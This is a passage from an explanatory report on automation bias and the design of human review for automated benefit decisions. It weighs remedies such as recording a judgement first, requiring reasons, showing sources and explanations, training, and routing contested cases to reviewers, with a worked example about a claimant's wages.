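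Blind decisions take a lot of time, and their results are easy to misread. At 45 minutes each, 100 of them take 75 hours. If they differ from the signed rulings in 15 per cent of cases, the tool may explain little of that, because two referees working without any tool might differ in 13 per cent. A difference also doesn't show which official was right. To keep the second official blind in Ruth's case, someone has to take the $600 out of the file and leave the payslips and letters in. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that checking a sample afterwards may find harm only once it has happened.

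Software can easily record how long officials spend on a case and which documents they open. Very short times are informative, since nobody reads a 200-page file in two minutes. Longer times reveal much less. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. People who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for other differences between them. Opening a document doesn't prove that someone has understood it, and officials who know that managers count clicks can just click more.

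Appeals show what happened to real people, but only to those who appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 50 claims, one in ten of those claimants appeals, and four in five of the appeals succeed. The agency will see four reversals. If it makes appealing harder, it will see fewer, and its decisions will appear to have improved. Fully rehearing a random sample of cases would avoid this problem but require many more hearings.

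### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

Most trials of remedies have used students, paid online participants or doctors working on written cases, so their results may not apply to officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it had all recruited experts to do tasks from their own work.

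One widely recommended remedy is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This makes them look at the evidence, and the record shows whether they later changed their minds. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, designs like this, which interrupt automatic acceptance, have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such designs failed.

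Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and had them either see the AI's opinion first or answer before consulting it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case.

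This is weak evidence against having officials record a judgement first. That step is meant to protect people when the tool is wrong, but the AI in the trial was very good and the researchers didn't plant errors in its answers. The trial does show that the step takes time and may bring no benefit when the tool is right. The doctors also pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and its answers unexpectedly seemed to follow theirs, although the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. A referee who tells a drafting tool what to expect may likewise get the same view back and mistake it for confirmation.

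Making a referee decide the whole case before seeing the draft ruling would use up most of the time the draft saves. An agency could instead require Ruth's referee to enter only what Ruth earned in each disputed fortnight, and which document shows it, before the draft appears.

People may also resent the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

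### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Requiring officials to give reasons only when they disagree with a system makes agreeing the easy choice. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested requiring reasons for both acceptance and rejection, in an experiment with 129 university students. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, but half of them, chosen at random, also had to write a reason for each decision.

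Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65 per cent. They also accepted more of the sound suggestions (86 per cent, compared with 81 per cent), so they had not simply become more suspicious. Giving reasons has some of the best experimental support among the remedies here.

However, the remedy was slow and left many errors in place. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time rose from about two minutes to about five. Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were empty, such as "worth adding". Officials with forty drafts a day could write "consistent with the record" each time, or ask a language model to write the reason for them. A narrower question, such as which document confirms that Ruth worked in the second fortnight, would be harder to answer without checking the documents.

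Beck and colleagues tested a design in which only rejecting the AI's figure took extra work. Some participants who rejected it had to enter the right figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work discouraged both good and bad objections, so those who had to enter a figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

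### Sources and explanations

Checking takes less effort when the source appears beside each fact. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which only about 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked when AI systems linked to their sources. Their own experiment put two documents for each claim on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64 per cent of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim.

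Participants still chose to use the AI's verdict 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73 per cent when it was right. Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so it didn't measure how much worse people would have done without them. But the results show that many people will read evidence that is one click away, at least when they have only two documents and five minutes to read them. An agency should still test whether its officials read the sources or merely feel reassured by them, as doctors seem to have been by citations.

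Some participants also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty, and this made them check less. Only 55 to 57 per cent opened every document when they had an explanation, compared with 83 per cent without one. The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people relied on the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

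For Ruth's referee, a sentence such as "earnings are consistent with employer records" would be worse than nothing, because it sounds as if somebody has already checked. It would be far more useful for the screen to show the calculation, "$3,900 ÷ 13 weeks × 2", because the referee could then see at once that the software had assumed thirteen weeks of work.

Arguments against the tool's answer can help too, but people seem to stop reading them closely if they appear every time. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing such arguments only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting made decisions worse. To show them selectively, an office tool would need to estimate how much each official trusted it.

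### Training and accountability

General warnings about automation bias had mixed results in the flight simulator, and practice on a tool's failures looks more promising. The 2025 EDPS paper cites research in which people who encountered failures during training showed less automation bias. Seeing errors may not be enough, though. Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong figures at the start, and this made no difference to how well they checked the next seven. But no one pointed out or explained the errors to those participants, as a trainer would. Ruth's referee would learn more from ten files in which wage averaging went wrong than from a lecture on psychology.

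Holding a named person accountable for a decision's accuracy can also help. *Check the box!* reports that this reduced automation bias in flight simulations. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the UK public sector, concludes that accountability seems to counteract some effects of automation bias.

People who know someone is watching may reject good advice in order to look independent. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers classifying images relied less on an AI when an observer could see how much they relied on it. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. If most of those recommendations are right, overruling them makes the work less accurate.

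Holding people accountable also doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, and it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only 75 pence, but people who don't understand a reporting rule will miss breaches of it however large the bonus. An agency would do better to hold a named official responsible for checking the disputed facts, and give that official time to check them, than to hold the official responsible for a particular rate of agreement.

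### When most human changes make things worse

The careful reviewer in the first example caught 80 per cent of the tool's errors and wrongly reversed about 1 per cent of its right answers. Suppose the same reviewer checks a better tool, which is wrong in five cases out of 1,000. The reviewer corrects four errors but reverses about ten right answers, so five wrong outcomes become about eleven. This happens even though the reviewer is as good as before, because the tool now makes very few errors that review could correct. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the tool is wrong in more than about 13 cases out of 1,000.

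Some medical results also suggest that the way people and software work together affects how much of the software's accuracy carries over into the final decision. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided doctors. Everett and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the model alone and the doctors who worked with it. Their model scored 87 or 90 per cent alone (the paper gives both figures), not significantly more than those doctors.

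Zerilli and colleagues argue that where a system performs substantially better than people, an agency should divide the work between them. Officials would handle what needs empathy or judgement and would effectively be barred from changing the system's part. Most bail judges' overrides would support such a rule, although the law may require an official to keep the power to disagree.

A blanket ban would be a mistake if the tool's errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 claimants stopped work partway through a quarter and that all five errors are among them, so the tool is wrong about one in four of this group. If the careful reviewer checks only those 20 files, the reviewer will correct four of the five errors and probably not reverse any right answers. At 25 minutes a file, this takes a little over eight hours, compared with more than 400 for checking everybody.

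When a tool is very accurate, reviewing every file is a poor way to reduce errors, but people still have work to do. They can find facts that never reached the database, such as a letter from an employer. They can make discretionary choices, such as whether to waive a repayment, for which there may be no correct answer to measure a tool against. They can hear claimants and answer for the result. Somebody also has to keep deciding a random sample of cases without the tool, because otherwise nobody will know whether it is still accurate. This work cannot make up for a bad tool, and the EDPS checklist advises against deploying any system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

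This is the argument for moving human effort from routine approval to contested facts and appeals. A referee who spends an hour glancing at thirty undisputed drafts will probably change nothing or make a few worse, but could settle Ruth's case by spending that hour on the phone with her employer.

People do not contest facts they never see, as happened with Robodebt. An agency that relies on claimants to dispute errors therefore has to show them each fact before acting on it, in a way that lets them recognise a mistake. A message such as "Our records show that you earned $600 between 3 and 16 March. Did you work in those two weeks?" would do this far better than a notice of overpayment.

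The agency also has to decide which undisputed cases reach a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. If the tool picks the doubtful cases, it will miss the errors it cannot detect, as software that averages wages would miss Ruth's case. The 2025 EDPS paper warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases. The agency could use a separate rule to send a referee every claim in which someone's job ended mid-quarter, and could check a random sample for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

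Moving effort to appeals works only if the appeal officer can re-examine the facts. That officer needs Ruth's payslips and her employer's letter, and has to decide what she earned without assuming that the $600 is right.
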